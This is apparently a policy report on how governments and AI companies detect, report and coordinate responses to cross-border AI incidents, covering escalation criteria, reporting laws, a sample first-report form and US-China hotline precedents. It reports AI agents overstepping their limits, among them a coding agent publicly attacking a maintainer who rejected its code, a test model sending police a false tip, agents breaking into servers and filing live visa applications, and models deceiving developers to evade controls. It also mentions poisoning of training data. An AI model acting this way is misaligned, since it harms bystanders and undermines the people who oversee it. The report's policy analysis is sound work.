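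The sixth criterion sets no minimum for harm in two countries. Read literally, it would call for escalation if an agent slightly damaged one server in France and another in Japan. The Medicare breach, which affected one country and did limited harm, would lead to an alert only if officials judged that it could easily have become severe. In this flowchart, most alerts are for incidents that have already failed the tests for escalation. A response arrangement should reverse the order, with members sending an alert as soon as a listed event occurs and considering severity afterwards.

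### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten cases, nine of them from the public AI Incident Database. They chose the cases to cover different risks and to include difficult ones, so the results do not show how often real incidents would need a response. They also changed details of most cases to see which changes would alter the outcome.

| Case | Outcome | Main reason |
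|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude by a group linked to China, 2025 | Escalate | Severe harm to infrastructure in several countries |
| Sexualised images of real people made with Grok, January 2026 | Escalate | Many linked cases, with harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users, from 2025 | Escalate | Deaths and hospital admissions linked to products used worldwide |
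| Russian military intelligence's influence campaign, 2024–26 | Escalate | Severe combined harm from linked incidents |
| False stories planted for AI models to learn from, part of the same campaign | Escalate | Severe harm that is hard to remove from trained models |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, January 2026 | Alert | Researchers reported the flaw and the company fixed it, but other platforms may share it |
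| A coding agent's public attack on a volunteer, February 2026 | Alert | Limited harm, but dangerous behaviour if it spread |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, November 2025 | Discard | No confirmed use of AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems, reported in April 2024 | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police before a school shooting in Canada, February 2026 | Discard | AI was not judged a cause of the attack |

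The coding agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent researched the volunteer and published a blog post accusing them of bias. Gomez and colleagues rated the harm at level 2 or 3 because it fell on one person, and found that the harm was not spreading. They chose an alert because an agent that retaliates against human oversight could do severe harm on a larger scale.

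An alert seems right, since there was little for governments to do together, but the assessment's reason for not escalating is doubtful. It assumes that the developer could still intervene, which nobody outside could have confirmed because nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on. On a strict reading of the third criterion, the case should have been escalated. Members could avoid such arguments by setting a time limit. The condition would be met if the government of the country where the agent runs could not confirm within, say, six hours that someone had stopped it.

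In the ricin case, Indian police had arrested a qualified doctor and seized chemicals for making the poison. No public evidence showed that the suspect had used AI, so the case failed the first criterion. It would have been escalated immediately if a model was confirmed to have given expert help, but only investigators or an AI company could establish that. Under the framework's own rule for unclear evidence, the case should arguably have stayed open. The paper raises the possibility of a "hold for investigation" status for suspected weapons cases. An alert that only asked the relevant company's government to check the company's records would serve the same purpose.

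The scoring was also inconsistent. The framework is supposed to cover every field, yet the scorers discarded the military case, which had the highest estimated severity of the ten, because it was military. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the chatbot case. One rates the combined harm as severe, while the other says the harm did not reach that level in any category. If the people who wrote the criteria apply them inconsistently without time pressure, rival governments will do so in an emergency. The test had no independent scorers or agreed right answers, so it can show which rules are unclear but not how accurate the framework is.

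### Why existing rules miss incidents

Many rules apply only after harm is confirmed. A company may know that someone has copied its model weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them. By the time someone dies or a power grid is damaged, many people may have copies. Gomez and colleagues would escalate without confirmed harm if time is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger developing and the harm it causes.

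Judging incidents one at a time hides harm that accumulates. At the peak, people were using Grok to make about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, but no single image would have called for an international response. Grouping incidents helps, but time limits can exclude related ones. Investigators linked the parts of the Russian campaign months or years after they happened, when a 90-day window would have closed. The activity described in three of the campaign's four database entries had left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems, and intelligence analysts, journalists and auditors found the connections. Members should therefore keep a record of past alerts and reopen old cases when new evidence connects them.

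Legal wording can also be impossible to apply quickly. The EU's AI Act counts an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident. A duty officer cannot determine overnight whether such an infringement has occurred. Governments could agree beforehand on a measurable substitute, such as an agent copying the personal records of more than 1,000 people.

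A harm that is always present in many countries will always meet a test for spread across borders. For example, according to Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Officials would have to respond to such a harm permanently or ignore it altogether. Banks, by contrast, set a normal level for fraud losses and act when losses rise well above it.

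A response arrangement would leave gradual psychological harm to other bodies, but it would face the same difficulty in deciding when to issue an alert about agents that constantly probe websites, as agents on Tencent's cloud did. Members could agree that failed probes need no alert unless their number suddenly rises.

### Thresholds in Californian and European law

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Incidents can be reportable below this threshold. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model is reportable if it leads to one death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can be reportable even without any harm,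 provided the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The numbers are a political choice. In an earlier version of the bill, the figure was more than 100 people, not 50, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to banks and other financial firms, has far lower thresholds. An incident must affect a critical service and, in most cases, cross at least two of several limits, which include more than 10 per cent of clients or more than 100,000 clients affected, a duration of over 24 hours, an impact in two or more EU countries, and costs above €100,000. Firms must also check monthly whether smaller incidents with the same apparent cause together crossed the limits over six months.

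| Law | What makes an incident reportable | Would it cover an agent that breaks in but hurts nobody? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or dangerous deception of the developer | No, unless the model also deceived its developer |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Probably not, unless it breached fundamental rights law |
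| DORA | Disruption of a critical financial service above set limits, or a malicious break-in that may cause data losses | Possibly, if it affected a critical service at a financial firm |

California's $1 billion threshold is several thousand times DORA's €100,000. It is far too high for an alert, and waiting for a loss that large would also make activation too late. DORA's thresholds are closer to what an alert needs, and its requirement that two be met resembles Annex 2. But applying them requires counting clients and costs, which a bank can do quickly but the victim of an unfamiliar AI agent often cannot.

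Under the nuclear accident convention, countries must notify others when a significant radioactive release may cross a border, without first counting the harm. The seven-level scale for the severity of nuclear accidents was introduced four years later to inform the public. Like the duty to notify, an AI alert could depend only on whether a listed event has occurred. To decide on activation, members could judge how fast the incident is growing by checking whether the agent is still running, how many countries it has reached, and whether anyone has shown that they can stop it.

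### How many activations would be false

Real crises will be rare, so even an accurate test will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that governments receive 1,000 reports a year, five of which concern real crises, and that the test for activation catches 90 per cent of the crises and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other reports. On average, it would flag 4.5 crises (90 per cent of 5) and 19.9 other incidents (2 per cent of 995), so about four in five of the 24.4 activations a year would be false. Members would start a joint response about every two weeks, usually for a false alarm, and many would soon stop taking part.

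A second check would change this. Suppose the first test leads only to an alert, and officials then examine the flagged cases more closely, confirming 95 per cent of the real crises among them and wrongly confirming 5 per cent of the rest. The last row of the table uses a looser first test, which catches 99 per cent of crises but wrongly flags 10 per cent of other reports.

| Procedure | Alerts a year | Activations a year | False activations | Crises missed |
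|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, which leads straight to activation | None | 24.4 | 19.9 (82%) | 0.5 |
| The same test for alerts, then a second check | 24 | 5.3 | 1.0 (19%) | 0.7 |
| A looser test for alerts, then a second check | 104 | 9.7 | 5.0 (51%) | 0.3 |

Adding a check to the original test removes most false activations but misses more crises, because a real crisis must then pass both. Using a looser test for alerts results in a quarter as many false activations as the single test and fewer missed crises. It produces about two alerts a week, which a duty office can handle. This is the main numerical reason to set a low bar for alerts and a high one for activation.

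The result depends on the second check using new evidence. Rereading the Tencent agents' messages would not have shown whether the agents were Claude, but the operator's records could have.

Nobody knows how many real crises to expect. If there were one a year instead of five, about 96 per cent of the single test's activations would be false. California will soon have some relevant data, because the first annual report on the critical safety incidents reviewed by its Office of Emergency Services is due on 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) treats incident monitoring as a source of evidence for refining the red lines that governments set. Members of a response arrangement should likewise expect to change their first thresholds within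 a year.

### Who may activate a response

Members also have to agree on who may decide that the conditions for activation are met.

| Who decides | Main advantage | How a rival could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| The affected state | It can see the damage and wants a quick response | By inventing a break-in to demand a competitor's records |
| The state of origin, where the operator is based | It can reach the operator and its records | By delaying until the evidence has gone |
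| Any member | Nobody can block a response | By starting one response after another on weak claims |
| A technical panel | Specialists can compare evidence from both sides | By withholding evidence or disputing who sits on the panel |
| An automatic rule | Members lose no time arguing | By staging an event that meets the condition, or keeping just below it |

Automatic rules work well when everyone can see the same measurement. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, which helps because a crash can develop within minutes. Chatham House suggests that crossing a red line, such as using AI to design a biological weapon, could similarly allow governments to start procedures like threat reporting. But AI incidents seldom come with a measurement that everyone accepts.

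An automatic rule can fail in a serious emergency, as one did in a World Bank insurance scheme for pandemics. For Ebola, the scheme's main fund paid out only after at least 20 deaths in a second country. An outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed more than 2,000 people between 2018 and 2020, but very few in neighbouring countries, so the fund paid nothing. Automatic rules are safer for alerts than for activation, because an error in an alert does little harm.

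A veto for the state of origin would be the easiest rule for Washington and Beijing to accept, but also the most harmful. Suppose AI agents run by an American company begin to disrupt payments in Brazil and South Africa a week before the company releases a new model. American officials could keep asking for more evidence until after the release, without denying that anything was wrong. Chinese officials could do the same for a Chinese company.

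An unlimited right to activate has the opposite weakness, because a government could report a break-in that never happened and ask for the foreign operator's records, which might reveal how an unreleased model works. It could also time the claim to get a competitor's product suspended. The accused government would find it hard to prove that nothing had happened, especially if its company ran thousands of agents that day.

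The best compromise is probably to let the affected state or the state of origin activate a response alone, and to require any other member to get a second member's agreement. The government making the claim should supply times, network addresses and an extract from its own logs, and keep the originals for a later review. Activation would entitle that government to a prompt answer about whether the suspected agent exists and whether someone has stopped it. Members would have to decide separately on any request to see the operator's records or suspend a system, so a false claim would gain little.

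A technical panel could give its opinion once the response had begun, but members should not have to wait for it. If a review found that a government had made a false claim in bad faith, that government would need another member's support for its next activation. This penalty would not work in a channel with only two members, so the United States and China would have to either let each other activate freely and accept some false claims, or ask specialists from a third country to examine disputed ones.

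## Getting incident reports from AI companies to governments

A government cannot warn others about an incident that its own companies have kept secret. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt and Brass argued that developers should report the safety information they have because policymakers need it.

### The route of a report

Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a hospital server in Brazil. The news has to go through five steps before the hospital can act on it, and it can stall at any of them.

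1. Company staff notice the break-in. This can take months. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.
2. Managers and lawyers decide to report it. They may want to establish the cause first, as OpenAI did during its month of silence over the Medicare breach.
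3. The company tells an authority in its own country. In the United States that may be a state office, because the states have passed reporting laws and Congress has not.
4. The authority tells the national point of contact. California's law allows its emergency office to pass reports to the federal government but does not oblige it to, and the channel with China is federal.
5. The point of contact calls its Brazilian counterpart, who has to find out who runs the server.

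Better monitoring would shorten the first step, but automated monitors miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The second step depends on a few managers, so employees need a way to report incidents without going through them. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess safety risks from retaliation if they tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger.

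### Who must report what, and by when

The table gives the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports, and what | To whom | Deadline for the first report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models, on serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary code, but the duty to report is law |
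| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, on critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Law since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, on the same incidents as in California | The state | 72 hours | Law, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators, on larger cybersecurity incidents | The cyberspace administration or the sector's regulator | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Binding since November 2025 |
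| US federal government | AI developers, with no settled list of events | Not settled | "Immediately" | An official demand with no stated penalty |
| Australia | No specific duty on AI developers yet | Not settled | None yet | The government has accepted a recommendation to set one |

The EU's system is the most complete. Companies that sign the Code use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the others must show compliance another way. After the first report, signatories send updates until they have resolved the incident. The Act also sets separate deadlines for high-risk systems, and a 2026 amendment requires some of their providers to report directly to the AI Office instead of through a member state. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, found only three provisions that set both a reporting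 period and a penalty for missing it, two of them from the EU.

China has the shortest reporting deadlines, though they were not written for AI. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as something to monitor and prevent. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026), a national standards committee followed it in September 2025 with guidelines for generative AI services, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. These documents are only guidance, and the binding deadlines come from cybersecurity rules that apply to whoever runs the affected network. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into someone else's server, the victim would have to report within hours, but the company that sent the agent might have no duty to report.

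Other countries' reporting rules have a different gap. Most of the 2026 incidents happened while companies were training or testing models, and the AI Act does not cover research models before they go on the market. SB 53 would not cover most break-ins that injure nobody. OpenAI could probably have followed every reporting rule then in force without informing Australia.

None of the rules in the table requires the authority that receives a report to warn another country. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list cross-border information sharing among the most evident gaps in the 24 countries they assessed. Members of a response arrangement would therefore have to promise to pass on reports of listed events. They would also have to promise to make their companies send a first notice within, say, 24 hours of staff noticing such an event, whatever the cause and whether or not the model is on sale.

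### What Washington has asked of AI companies

No federal law specifically requires AI developers to report incidents. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company promised four things:

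- internal controls to monitor its models
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its own board to oversee the rest

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord at length. Its controls are meant to stop models from accessing "technical systems in unintended ways", but the four commitments do not include telling the government when that happens. The accord is voluntary. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", and the accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

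The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to the White House statement in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they will form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum standards for their controls and "will aim" to have held the board committees' first meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish their work. An auditor checking a company's logs might well find an old break-in, but under the accord that finding goes to the company's board.

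Incident reporting is the job of another body, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days, until February, to make recommendations. Days after the announcement, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The task force responded that reporting and fixing such incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the story from Axios and Anadolu, notes that the report mentioned no sanctions or means of checking compliance. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing the reporting process. Clayton has said that the task force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar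 Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

The most detailed federal text is a set of ten voluntary practices published on 16 October by the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agency CISA. They apply mainly to training and testing, which the reporting laws cover poorly. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, companies should notify everyone whose systems an AI agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people repairing the damage. After making any legally required reports, they should also tell NIST's AI center and the NSA about incidents and near misses.

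The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's controls. This excludes cases where the agent acted on a prompt injection, an instruction that an outsider hides in text the agent reads. The distinction helps researchers who study why agents misbehave, but it is a poor trigger for a first report, as are other tests of cause or intent.

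Putting intelligence and defence officials in charge may also delay sharing reports with other governments. These officials can reach the White House quickly, but they are used to classifying what they learn, and a classified report is hard to send to Brazil and even harder to send to China. The basic facts should be marked as shareable from the start.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, proposed a stricter system on 7 October. Her six-point framework would have NIST write enforceable safety standards, require independent audits before release and protect employees who report problems. It also calls for reporting serious failures, sharing information about serious incidents with allies, and setting up a secure crisis channel with China modelled on the Cold War hotline. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) describes this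 as a policy proposal, not legislation. Senator Mark Warner had already introduced a narrower bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents.

Their chances improved in November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities in both parties support mandatory incident reporting to Congress. He is less hopeful about a strong general AI law, because overriding a veto would take 67 Senate votes and the Democrats will have 56 seats. Reports to Congress would not by themselves reach a duty officer in time. The fastest American fix might be for the six companies to add a fifth commitment to their accord, to tell one named federal office about any listed event within a day.

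### What companies fear

A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that this information helps a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Reports can also reveal trade secrets, such as what an unreleased model can do. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that fear of such exposure leads to under-reporting, and cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system, as a precedent.

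Concern for reputation also discourages reporting. Under a voluntary system, a company that reports ten break-ins looks worse than a competitor that had twenty and said nothing, and can lose customers to it. Companies sometimes report anyway. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications in the same month that it filed to sell shares to the public. A reporting duty that applies to every developer removes most of this disadvantage, which gives companies that already report a reason to want one.

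Aviation has dealt with similar fears for decades. Under the international rules on investigating air accidents, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, lawyers cannot use the accident board's reports as evidence in a suit for damages. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to NASA, which has run the reporting system since 1976 because pilots did not trust the aviation regulator, which could punish them. NASA removes the names, and the regulator normally waives its penalty if the pilot reported within ten days and the mistake was neither deliberate nor criminal.

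EU law combines this protection with a duty to report. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers and controllers to report certain events within 72 hours, and requires the authorities to remove personal details. It protects people from punishment for honest mistakes but not for gross negligence. *Beyond Predictable Paths* takes this as proof that mandatory reporting can work alongside lenient treatment of those who report.

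Aviation's reporting rules are an imperfect model for AI because they mainly protect individuals, who have little to gain from an unsafe flight. An AI company may have saved money or time by skipping a safeguard, and full immunity would reward it for that. A narrower protection would suit AI better. Courts and regulators could not use the first report against the company, but they could still obtain the underlying logs and punish any misconduct they find there. The company would lose the protection if it reported late or left out something it knew.

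Existing rules already give companies some protection when they report incidents. The EU's Code says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, SB 53 exempts reports from the state's public records law, and China's cybersecurity rules allow lighter penalties for operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests also offering liability protection or regulatory credit to companies that disclose near misses. Such credit makes most sense for near misses because nobody has been hurt and the authorities would otherwise never hear of them.

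A separate body could investigate the causes after the emergency, so the duty office could concentrate on stopping the agent and would have no part in assigning fault. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency for AI incidents, comparable to the boards that investigate air crashes.

Asking companies for less information also reduces their fear of reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that reports use broad categories instead of narrative text, with each category covering so many reports that no single one reveals much. This works for statistics, but the owner of a breached server needs the exact address and time. A first report therefore has to be short but specific, and it can leave out almost everything about how the model works.

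### Sharing among companies

Companies may find it easier to report incidents to each other than to governments. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* says the agreement's first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no figures or examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found it unclear exactly how the agreement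 was being used.

The Forum could speed up the response to a flaw that several companies' models share, but it is much less useful for warning governments. Its brief describes sharing information with governments as still to be explored, and the members it names include no Chinese developer. Its categories also mostly cover attacks on the models themselves, so an agent breaking into a third party's server doesn't fit them well.

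The Forum also argues that near misses belong in voluntary channels, and that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the cause already. Its members would have to follow any stricter rules, so they have an interest in opposing them. But the Forum is right about deadlines, and governments can address the problem by asking for less in the first report. A company that finds its agent on a foreign server can report that within a day and explain why it was there a month later. The Forum also worries that companies will share less if telling a competitor about a problem triggers a legal duty to report it. Governments can avoid this by counting the deadline from when staff notice the event, whether or not the company tells a competitor.

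### Whether company policies neglect coordination

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that even a company willing to report an incident is poorly prepared for what follows. In their published safety policies, frontier developers state which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they add when a model shows one. According to Mengesha, these policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies, cloud providers and governments would act together if prevention failed.

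Companies have a weak economic incentive to prepare for incidents, because one that slows a release or keeps a response team on standby pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. Vague plans also leave managers free to bargain later. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pay into a common fund to avert a climate disaster. Contributions collapsed when players did not know how much was needed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. Companies that don't know how others would respond to an AI crisis may likewise do too little.

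Later rules and guidance have made part of this argument out of date, and it is no longer fair to say that companies plan only for prevention. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The October practices cover shutting agents down, preserving evidence and checking containment before a restart. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had incident response programmes and was working on protocols specific to AI safety.

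The claim about coordination is better supported. All the dates the six companies accepted in December concern their own controls, auditors and boards. If an agent copied itself to three cloud providers, the accord does not specify whom the developer should call at each, or whether the providers should delete the copies or keep them as evidence. Even work on emergencies tends to favour prevention. Zhang and colleagues, writing about emergency preparedness in China, say they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes.

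Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans stating what they would do in a set of scenarios and what would make them act. A public authority would look for gaps and contradictions. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation, and those that failed to follow their plans could forfeit a bond. The bonds are unlikely to appeal to an administration that prefers self-policing, and no company would want a rival power to read a full account of its weak points. A shorter filing would provide much of the benefit. Each company could tell its own government whom to call at night, which systems that person may shut down without asking anyone, and which cloud providers they would call first.

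### A sample first report

Sidhu and colleagues found no standard form for reporting AI incidents and proposed a template. The illustrative template below covers only the urgent first notice and is filled in for the imaginary break-in at the Brazilian hospital. The company sends this notice to its own government, and the last column shows what could be shared abroad unedited.

| Field | Sample entry | Could it go abroad unedited? |
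|---|---|---|
| 1. Report number and time sent | 0147, 6 March 2027, 14:10 UTC | Yes |
| 2. Company and contact | The company's name and its duty officer's number | No, the government gives its own point of contact |
| 3. Listed event | Agent entered an essential-service system abroad without permission | Yes |
| 4. When it happened, and when staff noticed | 4 March, 22:30 UTC; 6 March, 09:15 UTC | Yes |
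| 5. System entered | Address of the hospital's booking server | Yes, to Brazil only |
| 6. Addresses and accounts the agent used | Two network addresses and one exposed login | Yes, to Brazil only |
| 7. Whether the agent is still running | Stopped at 09:40 UTC on 6 March, similar agents paused | Yes |
| 8. What it read, changed or left behind | Read appointment files, wrote two scripts, may have read passwords | Yes, to Brazil only |
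| 9. The agent's task | Find average waiting times at skin clinics | After a quick check for trade secrets |
| 10. Model and safeguards | Name of an unreleased model, and which safeguards were off | No, "unreleased model under test" is enough |

The company would mark each entry as confirmed, suspected or unknown, and could correct it later without penalty. The form has no fields for cause, fault or severity. Seven of the ten fields can go to Brazil unchanged, so an official could forward them in minutes.

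The ninth field, the model's task, will cause the most argument. The company may want to hide the task because it could show what the model is for, but it is also the best evidence that the break-in was an accident. A one-line description is usually enough. The company could make it more credible by attaching a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code calculated from the files. The code would reveal nothing secret to Brazil, but if investigators later saw the logs, they could recalculate the code, which would be different if anyone had changed the logs since the report.

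## Building a warning channel that rival governments will use

Brazilian officials would probably believe the first report about the hospital break-in. If the hospital were in Shanghai, Chinese officials might not answer the call, or might suspect that the report was cover for an American operation. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Rivals have built such channels before, and some worked much better than others.

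### How Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel

The plan grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a "protocol" to keep advanced models from non-state actors. The following week, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The Asia Society noted that Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington issued no matching statement.

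Expectations for the first AI talks between the US and China were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

Bessent went further on 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the proposal did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

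Trump and Xi agreed to the channel by the end of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September. The Chinese text, as summarised in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), covers the channel in one sentence and lists the planned memorandum between the two armed forces separately. The American text is no more detailed. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

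On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he wanted the wider dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and include an exchange of best practices for testing models before release. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

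The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November added little. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent spoke the next day about human involvement in military decisions.

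The next round of the dialogue, led by He and Bessent, is on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's UDN. The leaders' next opportunity to announce details is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

The public statements leave most practical matters open, including who would staff the channel, as EconoTimes noted in mid-November. The fullest Chinese list of open questions is in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The article calls for agreement on which incidents each side must report, how soon, what information they must share and what happens if they fail to. It also argues that without reports there will be no record of past cases to learn from. The account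 is unofficial, but it calls for firmer obligations than either government has announced.

### Why the Moscow hotline used text

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long message in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered terms. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link, which opened that August. The link used teleprinters rather than telephones. Leaders who talk through interpreters can mishear each other or speak in haste. A written message gives the other side time to translate it properly and consult experts, and leaves a record of what each government said.

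Each side wrote in its own language and supplied encryption keys through its embassy in the other's capital, which made messages very hard to forge. Operators tested the line every hour, often with passages from literature.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first used in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel was at war with Egypt, Jordan and Syria. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent aircraft from a carrier towards it. The Soviet Union, which had ships in the area and supported Egypt, could have concluded that the Americans were joining the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate, which anyone watching them could check. Premier Alexei Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt.

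The same line was much less useful for explaining motives. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. Carter publicly called this inaccurate because Soviet troops had just killed the president who was said to have invited them.

For routine notices, the two countries later added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which have staff on duty at all hours and use fixed message formats. According to the Kremlin, Russia sent the United States an automatic warning over this link about 30 minutes before it fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. Relations were very bad, but Russia had its own strong reason to make sure that nobody mistook the launch for a nuclear attack.

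A warning can also get lost after it arrives. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and took it for a possible American missile. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who had his nuclear briefcase opened. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. A ministry that receives an AI alert would have to pass it on to whoever is investigating the intrusion.

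### Calls that Beijing did not take

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. For hours after the collision, American diplomats tried to reach senior officials in Beijing, who did not take their calls. The two countries already had the equipment to talk, having agreed in 1998 on a direct line between their presidents.

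In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day, and China refused. Its defense ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

There are two common explanations for why Beijing may not answer a crisis call. One is that Chinese officials may have no authority to talk until the leadership has decided on a position, which can take longer than the crisis allows. The other is that Beijing uses contact to show approval or displeasure. It called off several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Some Chinese officials also suspect that crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China.

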